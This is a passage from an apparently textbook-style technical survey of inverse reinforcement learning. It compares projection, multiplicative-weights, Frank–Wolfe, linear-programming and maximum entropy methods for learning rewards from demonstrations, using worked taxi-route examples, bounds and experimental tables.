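| 3 | (0.058, 0.085) | 0.103 | B | 4.9% | (0.401, 0.425) |
| 4 | (0.079, 0.055) | 0.096 | A | 4.4% | (0.428, 0.406) |

The mismatch is the length of the weight vector, so the weights shrink as the mismatch does. Their direction also keeps changing. In round 2 speed counts 1.5 times as much as scenery, and in round 3 scenery counts nearly 1.5 times as much as speed. At the start of round 4 the mixture is still 87% route C, and by the driver's true reward it earns 0.46 less per trip than he does. The inequality limits this gap to 0.47, so the bound is nearly tight here.

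The mismatch takes about 180 rounds to fall to 0.01. The mixture approaches the driver's own proportions of 40% A, 40% B and 20% C, because no other mixture of these three routes has average features of (0.48, 0.48).

Starting from route A is much quicker. The first update gives a half-and-half mixture of A and B, with average features (0.5, 0.5). Both values are slightly higher than the driver's, so the weights become (−0.02, −0.02), which gives C the highest reward. The second update gives C a probability of 20%, which matches the driver's average features exactly.

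But the last reward used in this run gives negative weights to both speed and scenery. If a landslide closes A, C scores highest under this reward, while B scores highest by a narrow margin under the round 4 weights from the other run. Both runs use the same trips and have the same guarantee. The algorithm's output is the mixture, and the final weights only reflect what was left to correct, so they are not an estimate of the driver's reward.

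### How many rounds, how many demonstrations

Let D be the largest possible distance between two feature vectors. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, then D = √k/(1 − γ). The best policy under w does at least as well as the expert under w, so w·y ≥ w·μ_E, and therefore w·(y − x) ≥ ‖w‖². By Pythagoras, one projection step then gives

(new mismatch)² ≤ (old mismatch)² × (1 − (old mismatch)²/D²).

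It follows that 1/(mismatch)² grows by at least 1/D² in every round, and that the mismatch falls to ε within about D²/ε² = k/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds. Abbeel and Ng's own bound, which covers both algorithms, is

O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) ).

It has an extra logarithm because their proof applies the slowest rate of progress, the one near the end, to every round.

In practice the learner has only an estimate of μ_E from m demonstrations. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, controls the error in each feature. For the learner to earn within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

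m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

### The 2004 experiments

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithms on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 square regions, with one feature for each region. About a tenth of the regions carried a reward, and moves failed 30% of the time. The two versions converged at similar speeds, with projection slightly ahead. The learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. Copying the expert's actions directly required far more demonstrations, because the learner had to see the expert in a state before it knew what to do there.

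This result is real evidence that a compact reward model reduces the number of demonstrations needed, although the set-up suited the method. The true reward was linear in the features by construction, and the expert was optimal. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best policy from the algorithm's list, which isn't possible when that reward is unknown.

In the driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers picked a policy by inspection. The learned controllers recognisably reproduced every style. With 15 features, the bounds require thousands of rounds and thousands of demonstrations even for a tolerance of 10%, so they are very pessimistic here.

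The weights behind the selected policies mostly look sensible. The careful style, for example, has negative weights for collisions and for driving off the road. But in one style the demonstrator drove off-road on the right and returned to the right lane only to hit cars. He spent 71% of the time off-road, yet the right lane got a slightly higher weight (0.059) than the off-road area on the right (0.056). In another, the demonstrator never left the middle lane, and the algorithm gave the right lane a weight of −0.51 and the left lane −0.28, although nothing in the demonstration suggests that he disliked one more than the other.

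### A game against the reward

Matching the expert means doing almost as well, but also almost as badly. Syed and Schapire wanted to keep the first half without the second. They treat the problem as a game between a learner, who chooses a mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent, who chooses the reward that makes the learner look worst compared with the expert:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ].

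The opponent's weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. This assumes the designer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of a feature is never worse. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* would be the same if the opponent had to move first. The learner could then reply with a policy that is optimal for the chosen reward and therefore at least as good as the expert's, so v* is never negative.

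Their algorithm gives every feature an equal weight at the start and fixes the number of rounds T in advance. In each round it does the following:

1. Scale the weights so that they sum to 1, and find the best policy under them.
2. For each feature i, compute a score Gᵢ = ((1 − γ)(μᵢ − μ_E,ᵢ) + 2)/4, which lies between 0 and 1 and is high if the policy collects more of the feature than the expert does.
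3. Multiply the weight of feature i by β to the power Gᵢ, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T)).

Since β is below 1, features on which the learner already beats the expert lose weight relative to those on which it lags. The final policy mixes all T policies with equal probabilities.

The proof starts with each round's policy, which is the best reply to that round's weights and so beats the expert by at least v* under them. With multiplicative updates, the opponent's average result over the T rounds is known to be almost as good as what the best fixed weights would achieve, with a gap proportional to √(ln k/T)/(1 − γ). The mixture therefore earns at least the expert's value plus v*, minus that gap, under any fixed weights, including the true ones. Making the gap smaller than ε takes a number of rounds proportional to ln k/((1 − γ)²ε²).

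The number of features enters the two methods differently. The projection method measures a distance that adds up k squared errors, so D² is proportional to k. The multiplicative method only has to shift weight towards the worst feature, and starting from equal weights, it can do that in a number of rounds that grows with ln k. The advantage depends heavily on k, as the table shows for a total error of 10% of the largest possible value, a 5% chance of failure and exact planning:

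| What the guarantee requires | 15 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds, projection, by Abbeel and Ng's formula | 52,000 | 5.2 million |
| Rounds, projection, without the extra logarithm | 6,000 | 400,000 |
| Rounds, multiplicative weights | 11,000 | 28,000 |
| Demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng | 19,000 | 2.1 million |
| Demonstrations, Syed and Schapire | 11,500 | 19,000 |

Under the sharper analysis, projection needs fewer rounds than the multiplicative method when there are 15 features, but far more when there are 1,000. Syed and Schapire believe that the smaller number of demonstrations their analysis requires is also enough for projection, in which case the algorithms differ only in the number of rounds.

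### How the game policy beats the expert

For the driver with mixed trips, the best strategy in the game is to take A half the time and B half the time. Its average features are (0.5, 0.5), both higher than the driver's, so v* is 0.02. The learner earns 3.47 per trip under the driver's true reward, compared with the driver's 3.33. The projection method would have copied the driver's two trips in ten along C.

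The opponent's best weights here are (0.5, 0.5), in the same proportion as the driver's true weights. This match isn't evidence that the game has recovered the driver's reward, because the weights come almost entirely from the layout of the routes and are the same for any mix of trips except all A or all B.

Knowing the features' signs allows the learner to improve on the expert. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can list both the feature and its negative. This barely increases the number of rounds, which depends on ln k, but doing it for every feature forces v* to zero, and the learner goes back to imitating the expert.

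Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator of their own. The features counted speed as good, and collisions and off-road driving as bad:

| Demonstrator | Policy | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Multiplicative weights | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
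| Slow, tries to crash and leave the road | Demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical. When the demonstrator drove badly, the learner found the same policy it would have found with no demonstrator, so the designer's signs, not the demonstrations, determined the policy. Whether the learner succeeded also depends on whose reward counts as the true one. A demonstrator who wants to hit cars has a reward with the opposite sign on collisions, and the learner fails completely by that reward. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it applies only to rewards that agree with the designer's signs. This benefits a designer who wants safe driving, but the learner is no longer inferring what the demonstrator wanted.

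### Projection as a Frank–Wolfe method

The feature expectations of all policies fill a polytope, a many-dimensional polygon, whose corners come from deterministic policies, which never randomise. The closest match to the expert is the point of this polytope nearest to μ_E. There are too many corners to list, because with four actions in each of 16,384 cells, the number of deterministic policies has nearly 10,000 digits.

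Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, noticed that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, published in 1956. The Frank–Wolfe method replaces the objective with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the corner of the feasible set that minimizes this approximation, and moves part of the way toward it. With the objective h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖², that corner is the average feature vector of the optimal policy for the reward weights μ_E − x, which an ordinary planner can find. Existing theory of the Frank–Wolfe method bounds the number of rounds without the logarithm in Abbeel and Ng's bound.

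The objective h is strongly convex, so the nearest point is unique. This uniqueness concerns feature expectations, and it doesn't carry over to the reward or even to the policy, since different mixtures can have the same averages. (Maximum entropy methods make matching a constraint and pick the most random behaviour that satisfies it.)

Strong convexity doesn't give the plain method a linear rate either. One of the following would also have to hold:

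- The expert's features lie strictly inside the polytope.
- The feasible set is itself strongly convex, with no flat sides.
- The gradient stays away from zero over the whole set.

The polytope has flat sides, and an optimal expert's features lie on its boundary. Features estimated from demonstrations may lie outside it. The driver with mixed trips is an exception, because he occasionally uses route C, which puts his average strictly inside the triangle of routes. The plain method converges linearly for him, but in the run from route C the mismatch eventually shrinks by only 0.3% per round.

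The remedy goes back to Wolfe in 1970. The plain method can only add new policies, so a bad early choice fades slowly as the others dilute it. In Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi's *An Affine Invariant Linear Convergence Analysis for Frank-Wolfe Algorithms* (2013), the variant with "away steps" can also remove weight from a policy already in the mixture, whenever that direction is steeper. For apprenticeship learning, Zahavy and colleagues obtain

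h(x_t) ≤ h(x₁) e^(−ρt), with ρ = (1 − γ)² C²/(8k),

when the expert's features are achievable. The number of rounds then grows with log(1/ε), whereas the game method can't do better than 1/ε². The constant C is the facial distance of the polytope, the smallest gap between one of its faces and the corners that are not on that face (or any mixture of those corners). It depends on the environment and the features, and Zahavy and colleagues leave open how to bound it. If C is tiny, a linear rate can be slower than a sublinear one for any number of rounds that anyone would run.

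In the route example, the quantity C is the distance from route C to the line between A and B, about 0.14. If we use the actual distance between A and B instead of the general limit on D, the theorem guarantees a mismatch below 0.01 within about 3,900 rounds. The actual run needs far fewer. The algorithm behaves exactly like plain projection for about 90 rounds, then takes an away step from route C, which lies almost directly behind the target. That step reduces the mismatch from about 0.019 to below 0.002 in one round.

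Zahavy and colleagues tested away steps on a 5 × 5 grid and a three-lane driving simulator, averaging ten runs in each. In both, the feature mismatch fell clearly faster with away steps than with plain projection. Their planner and feature estimates were approximate, and the gap between the methods widened as they made these more accurate. Both algorithms minimise the feature mismatch, so measuring it is a fair test of their speed but provides no new evidence about the learned rewards.

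### Doing without the planner

All of these methods solve a full planning problem in every round. At the end of their 2004 paper, Abbeel and Ng suggested working directly with how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, carried this out. Let d(s, a) be the discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Numbers d(s, a) ≥ 0 belong to some policy exactly when they balance:

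Σₐ d(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′) for every state s,

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a′. In words, the visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Feature expectations are linear in d, so the whole game becomes one linear program: maximise the learner's smallest lead over the expert on any feature, subject to these balance conditions.

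In Syed and colleagues' experiments, an off-the-shelf solver was up to 100 times faster than existing methods. The solution is also a single policy, which takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the sum of d(s, a) over all actions in s. The same formula converts any mixture of policies into one policy with the same feature expectations.

Every linear program has a second linear program associated with it, called its dual, and here the dual variables include the reward weights. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that if the expert is optimal, the weights that solve the dual are exactly those under which the expert is optimal. For the driver who always takes A, these are all the pairs of weights that give speed at least half of the total, so the theorem describes the ambiguity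 precisely without reducing it.

The linear program has a variable for every state and action, so it can't be used for large problems. Kamoutsi and colleagues instead describe the visit frequencies and the state values with a modest number of features each. In each round, their algorithm takes a few samples from a simulator and slightly adjusts the frequencies, the values and the reward weights together. It uses no planner, and the number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of states. With high probability, the learner is worse than the expert by at most ε plus an approximation error, which depends on how well the chosen features can represent the solution.

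That last term may make the whole bound uninformative. The bound on it multiplies the misfit in the visit frequencies by at least 4/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, a total misfit of 1% contributes at least 4, but on the theorem's scale no two policies can differ by more than 2. The error vanishes if the features can represent the solution exactly, but it is hard to choose such features without knowing the solution. The reported experiments are preliminary and use a simple problem with few enough states to list.

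An earlier workshop version, *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021), drops the reward weights. It uses random subgradient steps to minimise the feature mismatch plus a penalty for breaking the balance conditions. Its guarantee is relative to the best policy the chosen features can express, so it too depends on the designer's choice of features. For the visit-frequency features, Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest recording several imperfect experts that are easy to obtain and letting the algorithm improve on them.

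## Maximum entropy methods: constraints met at the optimum of a convex problem

The projection method has no rule for choosing among the mixtures that match the expert's average features. The maximum entropy method, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, chooses the most random behaviour that matches those averages. This choice also links the behaviour to a set of reward weights, which can be found by solving a convex problem.

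### From entropy to the exponential rule

The entropy of a probability distribution over routes is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

It is zero for a driver who always takes the same route, and it reaches its maximum of ln 3, about 1.10, for one who takes all three equally often. The problem that Ziebart and colleagues pose is to

maximise H(p) subject to Σ pᵢfᵢ = μ_E,

where fᵢ is the feature vector of route i and the probabilities sum to 1. They argue that any less random distribution would favour some routes for reasons the features don't supply.

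The standard way to solve this attaches a multiplier to each constraint: a vector w for the features and a number ν for the sum of the probabilities. At the maximum, the derivative of

H(p) + w·(Σ pᵢfᵢ − μ_E) + ν(Σ pᵢ − 1)

with respect to each pᵢ is zero. Hence −ln pᵢ − 1 + w·fᵢ + ν = 0, and so

pᵢ = exp(w·fᵢ)/Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(w·fⱼ).

This is the exponential rule that generated the driver's ten trips, and the multipliers w act as reward weights. One extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 (e) times as likely. The derivation shows what to predict when one knows only people's average features, but it doesn't show that people choose by this rule.

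Substituting the solution back leaves a function of w alone, called the dual:

D(w) = ln Z(w) − w·μ_E.

Entropy is concave and the constraints are linear, so minimising D over w solves the original problem. D is the same as G, the objective of the first hand-run loop, except that it replaces the best route's reward with ln Z, a smoothed maximum that exceeds that reward by at most ln 3.

Differentiating ln Z gives Σ pᵢfᵢ, the average features of the learner. The gradient of D is therefore

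∇D(w) = Σ pᵢfᵢ − μ_E,

which is the feature mismatch. It is zero exactly where the constraint holds. The second derivative is the covariance matrix of the features under the learner's own distribution, and a covariance matrix never has negative curvature, so D is convex. A proof that an algorithm reaches the minimum of D is thus a matching guarantee as well as an optimisation guarantee, and the performance guarantee follows by the argument from the previous section. D(w) also equals the average negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the demonstrated routes. Minimising it is the same as fitting the weights by maximum likelihood.

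### The driver's weights

For the ten trips, matching (0.48, 0.48) requires p_A + 0.4p_C = 0.48 and p_B + 0.4p_C = 0.48. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the only solution is 40% A, 40% B and 20% C. Routes A and B must each be twice as likely as C, so

0.6w₁ − 0.4w₂ = ln 2 and 0.6w₂ − 0.4w₁ = ln 2.

Both weights are therefore 5 ln 2 (about 3.47), which matches the driver's true weights. The first loop and maximum margin planning both ended at zero on the same trips. If a landslide closes route A, B has a higher value (3.47) than C (2.77) under these weights, and the driver also prefers B.

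Maximizing entropy has no effect here, because only one distribution over the three routes has the right averages. It does have an effect if we add a fourth route, the road past the school from the previous section, which has the same listed features as A and which the driver never takes. Maximum entropy splits A's 40% equally between the two roads, since their features are identical. The weights that produce this split are 2 ln 2 for speed and 3 ln 2 for scenery, about (1.39, 2.08). Although the driver's trips haven't changed, adding a route to the designer's list makes him seem to care more about scenery, because he now has two fast roads to choose from and still drives fast no more often.

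The constraint holds only at the optimum. Gradient descent from zero weights, with a step size of 1, gets there slowly:

| Round | Weights | Length of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.019 |
| 150 | (1.49, 1.49) | 0.010 |
| 810 | (3.25, 3.25) | 0.001 |
| 1,770 | (3.46, 3.46) | 0.00005 |

A designer who stops once the mismatch is below 0.02 would accept the starting point, a reward of zero. With that reward, the learner picks routes at random and earns only 0.09 less per trip than the driver, so the performance guarantee holds even though the algorithm has learned nothing.

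Progress is slow because D is nearly flat in one direction. At the optimum, its curvature is 0.4 in the direction that trades speed against scenery, but only 0.0032 in the direction that raises both weights together. Raising both weights mainly makes C rarer, and C's features are so close to an even mix of A's and B's that the averages hardly change. This flatness also makes the fitted weights sensitive to chance. In this example, they rank B above C exactly when the driver took B more often than C. In ten-trip samples from this driver, B is more frequent than C about 74% of the time, C is more frequent 15% of the time, and the two are tied in the rest.

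### When a route never appears

Suppose the ten trips had been five by A and five by B. The averages would then be (0.5, 0.5), and matching them would require C to have a probability of exactly zero. No finite weights achieve this, since exp(w·f) is always positive. The same holds for problems with many steps, where *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that under any bounded reward the maximum entropy policy gives positive probability to every path the environment allows.

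D now has no minimiser, like eˣ. It keeps falling towards its lower limit while the weights grow:

| Round | Weights | Probability of C | Length of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | (11.4, 11.4) | 4.8% | 0.0068 |
| 10,000 | (23.0, 23.0) | 0.50% | 0.00071 |
| 100,000 | (34.5, 34.5) | 0.05% | 0.00007 |

The algorithm converges by the usual stopping rules, because both the objective and the mismatch stabilize. But the weights keep growing, by about 11.5 each time the number of rounds increases tenfold, so the reward it returns depends on how many rounds it runs.

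Of ten-trip samples from this driver, 11.9% omit at least one route, and in all of them the weights diverge. A sample omits C with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, and omits A or B with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, each. With twenty trips, the share of samples that omit at least one route falls to 1.2%.

More data doesn't help when the expert never errs. The driver who always takes A has features at a corner of the triangle of routes, so his weights also grow without limit, and maximum entropy has no finite solution for him. Their direction approaches that of (0.6, −0.4), the direction of the maximum margin weights for the same driver, so both sets of weights rank C above B after the landslide. Maximum margin planning does give finite weights for this driver, but it fails on the inconsistent one.

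### Relaxing the constraint

The usual remedy is to stop asking for an exact match. A sample average is only an estimate, so the designer can let the learner's average for each feature differ from it by up to a tolerance ε. The dual of this relaxed problem is

D(w) + ε(|w₁| + |w₂|),

the old objective plus a penalty on the absolute weights. Ziebart and colleagues credit this equivalence to Dudík and Schapire and note that the tolerance for each feature should reflect how uncertain its average is. At the optimum, every feature with a nonzero weight misses its target by exactly ε. For the two sets of ten trips, the results are:

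| Tolerance ε | Weights, trips split 5–5–0 | Weights, trips split 4–4–2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No finite solution | (3.47, 3.47) |
| 0.001 | (19.5, 19.5) | (3.16, 3.16) |
| 0.01 | (7.52, 7.52) | (0.77, 0.77) |
| 0.02 | (3.47, 3.47) | (0, 0) |

Every positive tolerance gives finite weights, but no single tolerance works for both samples. The one that happens to recover the true weights from the first set of trips gives weights of zero for the second.

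With ten trips, the standard error of each average feature is about 0.14. If the designer sets the tolerance ε to match this uncertainty, the learned reward is zero, because the weights stay at zero for any ε above 0.013. This result is reasonable, since a 4–4–2 split is weak evidence that the driver isn't choosing at random. He would have to make about 1,100 trips before the standard error fell below 0.013.

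The squared penalty of maximum margin planning, (λ/2)‖w‖², also keeps the weights finite. At the optimum, the length of the mismatch is λ times the length of the weight vector. Limiting the length of the weight vector has a similar effect, and in the boundary case the solution's weight vector has the maximum length allowed. Any of these methods makes the answer depend on the units of the features again. Without them, measuring scenery in units ten times smaller would only divide its weight by ten and leave every route's reward unchanged.

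### Many steps and uncertain outcomes

A road network has too many paths to list, so the 2008 algorithm computes Z and the average features without listing every path. It works backwards from the destination and, at each junction, sums the exponentiated rewards of all paths from there to the destination. The probability of taking a turning is the share of that sum that comes from paths starting with it. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to compute how often the learner visits each road, which gives the gradient.

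This is exact, up to a fixed limit on path length, when every action has only one possible outcome. With random outcomes the exact distribution is intractable, and Ziebart and colleagues approximated it by multiplying each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its random events. They assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

The approximation goes wrong when the outcome of a choice is random. Suppose a ring road always gives a reward of 2, while a bridge gives 4 when it is open and 0 when it is closed, each half the time. Both average 2. The formula gives the bridge a total of ½e⁴ + ½e⁰ = 27.8 and the ring road e² = 7.4, so it predicts that the driver takes the bridge on 79% of trips, as though he could choose to find it open. If he actually splits his trips evenly, a learner using this formula would infer that he dislikes bridges by about 1.3 units of reward.

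Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey published the causal version in 2010. It maximises only the entropy of the choices, each given what the driver knows when he makes it, and leaves out the randomness of the environment. Its solution, the soft-optimal policy, comes from a recursion that starts at the last step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

V(s) = β ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/β),

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

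Here s′ is the random next state, and β, often called the temperature, sets the weight on randomness relative to reward. The route example has β = 1. As β approaches zero, V becomes the ordinary maximum and the recursion ordinary planning. Because the average over next states now comes before the exponential, the bridge and the ring road get equal probabilities. When outcomes are certain, the causal version and the path version agree.

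The weights again minimise a dual, which has the form

L(w) = max over π of [ w·μ(π) + βH(π) ] − w·μ_E,

where H(π) is the causal entropy. Minimising L over w makes this a min-max problem. It is the game of the previous section with a bonus for randomness and with the order of the players reversed. For any fixed policy the expression is a straight-line function of w, and the maximum of straight lines is convex whether or not outcomes are random. Its gradient is once more the learner's feature expectations minus the expert's.

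### Min-max and maximum likelihood

We can also fit the weights by choosing those that make the expert's recorded actions most likely under the soft-optimal policy. In the route example this gives the same answer as the dual. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the two objectives agree, apart from the factor β, whenever outcomes are certain, and also in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations. With random outcomes and finite data, they differ by a term for luck, which compares the value of each state the expert landed in with the average value of the states he might have landed in. This term averages out over infinitely many trips, but ten trips are too few for that.

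The difference matters because the luck term can destroy convexity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two steps and two states, x and y. From x, action a leads to y for certain, while action b leads to x or y with equal probability. On the last step, action a earns θ_x in state x or θ_y in state y, and b earns nothing. The data consist of one trajectory, in which the expert gambles with b, lands in y and then takes a. They evaluate the negative log-likelihood at two pairs of weights and at the point halfway between them, and the min-max objective follows from the same formulas:

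| (θ_x, θ_y) | Negative log-likelihood | Min-max objective |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.292 | 0.346 |
| (−1, 3), halfway | 1.643 | 0.275 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.480 | 0.426 |

The halfway point has a worse likelihood than either end, which is impossible for a convex function. So a method that only goes downhill is not guaranteed in general to find the most likely reward, even when the reward is linear. Neural-network rewards lose convexity for another reason, covered later. Ziebart and colleagues noted in a 2008 footnote that the likelihood is non-convex under random outcomes, and they sketched an iterative procedure for it without a convergence proof.

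Min-max stays convex by comparing total features, which partly reflect luck, and this makes it less accurate. If the expert found the bridge open on most of his recorded trips by chance, his average features are better than his choices would usually produce. The likelihood depends only on the choices, so this noise affects it less. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can combine the statistical efficiency of the likelihood with the tractability of min-max.

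### How many demonstrations the weights need

For linear rewards, the same paper improves the statistical guarantee for min-max. Let ŵ be the weights fitted to n demonstrations and w* those that would come from unlimited data. With high probability, and for large enough n,

(ŵ − w*)ᵀ H (ŵ − w*) ≤ constant × d*/n,

plus a term that shrinks as 1/n². H is the curvature matrix of the objective at w*, and d* is an effective number of parameters. If the expert is soft-optimal for some reward in the class and outcomes are certain, d* is β times the number of features. Random outcomes increase it. The excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the fitted policy predicts the expert's trajectories than the best policy in the class, also falls as 1/n. Earlier bounds on this kind of excess error fell only as 1/√n.

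The theorem assumes a fixed number of steps, independent demonstrations, bounded features and weights, and a positive β. It also assumes that H has positive curvature in every direction, so that any change in the weights changes the behaviour. It doesn't require the expert to visit every state or to be soft-optimal. If the expert isn't soft-optimal, the weights converge to the best fit in the class, which may differ considerably from what the expert wants.

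The error that falls as 1/n is a squared error weighted by curvature, so the distance between the fitted and true weights falls as 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many trips. For the taxi driver, classical large-sample theory gives an average weighted squared error of 2/n. The unweighted average is 315/n, which is much larger because the weighting counts the flat direction so little. The typical distance from the true weights is then 0.56 with 1,000 trips and 0.056 with 100,000. The same theory gives an average excess divergence of 1/n, compared with 0.044 for a learner that has no reward and picks routes at random. By this estimate, the fitted weights predict new trips worse than that learner does until there are about 23 trips.

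The theorem itself applies only after far more trips, about 185,000 from this driver with the constants in the proof and 95% confidence. The number is this large mainly because the smallest curvature, 0.0032, appears in the denominator. A second version of the theorem holds for any number of trips, but its bound on the squared error is about 400 times as large if the designer limits the weights to a length of 5.

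Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound for experts who are soft-optimal under a linear reward in a deterministic environment. For any estimation method and any neighbourhood of candidate rewards, however small, when n is large some reward in the neighbourhood produces a squared error of at least c·βd/n with probability at least one half, where d is the number of features. No method can therefore beat the 1/n rate in this setting. The constant c in their proof is about 0.00014, so the upper and lower bounds have the same rate but differ widely in value.

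The faster rate doesn't extend to performance. Their bound on how far the learner's return falls below the expert's, under any reward in the class, has one term that still shrinks as 1/√n and a fixed term equal to β times the range of the entropy. The designer can reduce the fixed term by lowering β as the data grow. The paper contains no experiments, and its authors say empirical work is needed to see how the results apply in practice.

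### Learning from samples of the environment

All of these results concern the exact solution of the optimisation problem, and computing it seems to call for a model of the environment and a full planning run for every change of weights. Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, do without both. In each round their algorithm does the following:

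1. It runs the current policy in a simulator and estimates the value of every action in every state, and the policy's feature expectations.
2. It makes each action's probability proportional to exp(estimated value/β). This is one improvement step, not a full solution.
3. It moves the weights a small distance along the estimated feature mismatch and back inside their limits.

The proof works because the reward changes slowly. With weight steps proportional to 1/√T over T rounds, the policy stays within about 1/√T of optimal for the current reward. The weights do almost as well as the best fixed weights would have against the same sequence of policies. Together these facts show that, under the average of all the rewards produced, the expert is within ε of soft-optimal after a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². A further error remains if no reward in the class makes the expert soft-optimal.

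Getting a policy within ε of the expert's takes samples in proportion to 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for bringing the expert's shortfall under the learned reward down to ε. The shortfall is proportional to the divergence between the expert's policy and the learned one. By Pinsker's inequality, this divergence is at least twice the square of the difference in action probabilities, so bringing the difference down to ε means bringing the shortfall down to about ε². For ε = 0.01, this takes on the order of 100 million samples rather than 10,000, ignoring constants.

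The constants may well dominate. The main exploration assumption is that, for some limit ϑ, the optimal policy for the current reward visits no state more than ϑ times as often as the current policy does. This holds if every state is a possible starting state, but with 1,000 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed limit is 100,000, and the number of rounds grows with its square. The result about the policy also assumes that the expert visits every state. The simulator must be able to start from any state and action, and each pair needs fresh runs in every round, which Renard and colleagues concede may be infeasible for large problems.

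The sample counts refer to the simulator, not to demonstrations. The bound has a term for truncating the expert's trajectories but none for having few of them, so it is safest to read it as a result about accurately known expert features. It holds on average over runs and doesn't guarantee the result of any single run. Like the SCIRL bound, it measures how well the expert does under the learned reward. Entropy makes this test stricter, because a reward of zero now has only one optimal policy, which is to choose at random. But with β = 1, the taxi driver is within 0.044 of optimal even for a reward of zero, so the guarantee rules out having learned nothing only if ε is below 0.044. Renard and colleagues ran no experiments either.

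### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

The main experimental evidence from 2008 is the taxi study on which the route example is based. Ziebart and colleagues recorded the taxis' positions for 12 weeks and fitted the traces to a map with more than 300,000 road segments, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403. Each path had 22 features, which counted miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and turns by kind. They used the same weights for all drivers and destinations.

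The task was to predict the route of a held-out trip from its start and end. The alternatives were the fastest route, maximum margin planning and an action-based model, which applies Neu and Szepesvári's exponential rule to the best route behind each turning:

| Method | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips matched for at least 90% of their length | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
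| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that maximum entropy's lead over the other methods is statistically significant at the 1% level. It beats maximum margin planning by 3.5 percentage points in matched distance and 6.4 points in closely matched trips. Maximum entropy's better performance fits the theory, since 25 drivers in real traffic rarely have one clearly best route. Still, maximum margin planning beat the fastest route, so its weights can't have collapsed to zero as they did for the three routes.

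The lead over the action-based model is smaller, at one or two points. Based on the gap in log probability, maximum entropy makes a typical path about 2.9 times as likely, although the paper describes these paths as training paths in one place and withheld paths in another. Ziebart and colleagues explain the difference with an example of three equally good paths, two of which share their first road. The action-based model gives each first road 50%, so the path with its own first road gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each path a third, because it counts all the continuations after a turning, not only the best one.

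This is decent evidence that the learned costs help to predict where taxis go, and the variety of destinations makes it a harder test than repeating a single trip. But it isn't a direct test of the theorem. To save time, the experiment compared each demonstrated path only with a limited class of reasonably good paths, so any matching holds within that class. The optimiser also in effect penalised the absolute values of the weights, which relaxes the matching constraint. Some of the learned costs are easy to interpret, such as a fixed cost equivalent to 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which discourages paths made of many short roads. But as the school road example showed, the weights can change when the list of alternatives does, and the paper doesn't report how a different class of paths would have affected them.

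## Which reward is found: identifiability, transfer and wrong models of the expert

The maximum entropy method recovered the taxi driver's weights because each trip was a single choice and his reward was a weighted sum of two listed features. Most experts make a sequence of choices. An immediate reward for an action can then produce the same behaviour as a later reward that the action leads to, so an algorithm that has converged may have found either one.

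### Two doors

An expert stands in a hall with two doors. Door a leads to room X, which gives a reward of 1, and door b leads to room Y, which gives 0. The expert then returns to the hall from either room and chooses again. With a discount factor of 0.9, door a is worth 0.9 more than door b, because the reward comes one step after the choice and later rewards don't depend on which door was chosen. An expert who never errs always takes door a. A soft-optimal expert with temperature 1 takes it with odds of e^0.9 to 1, or 71% of the time.

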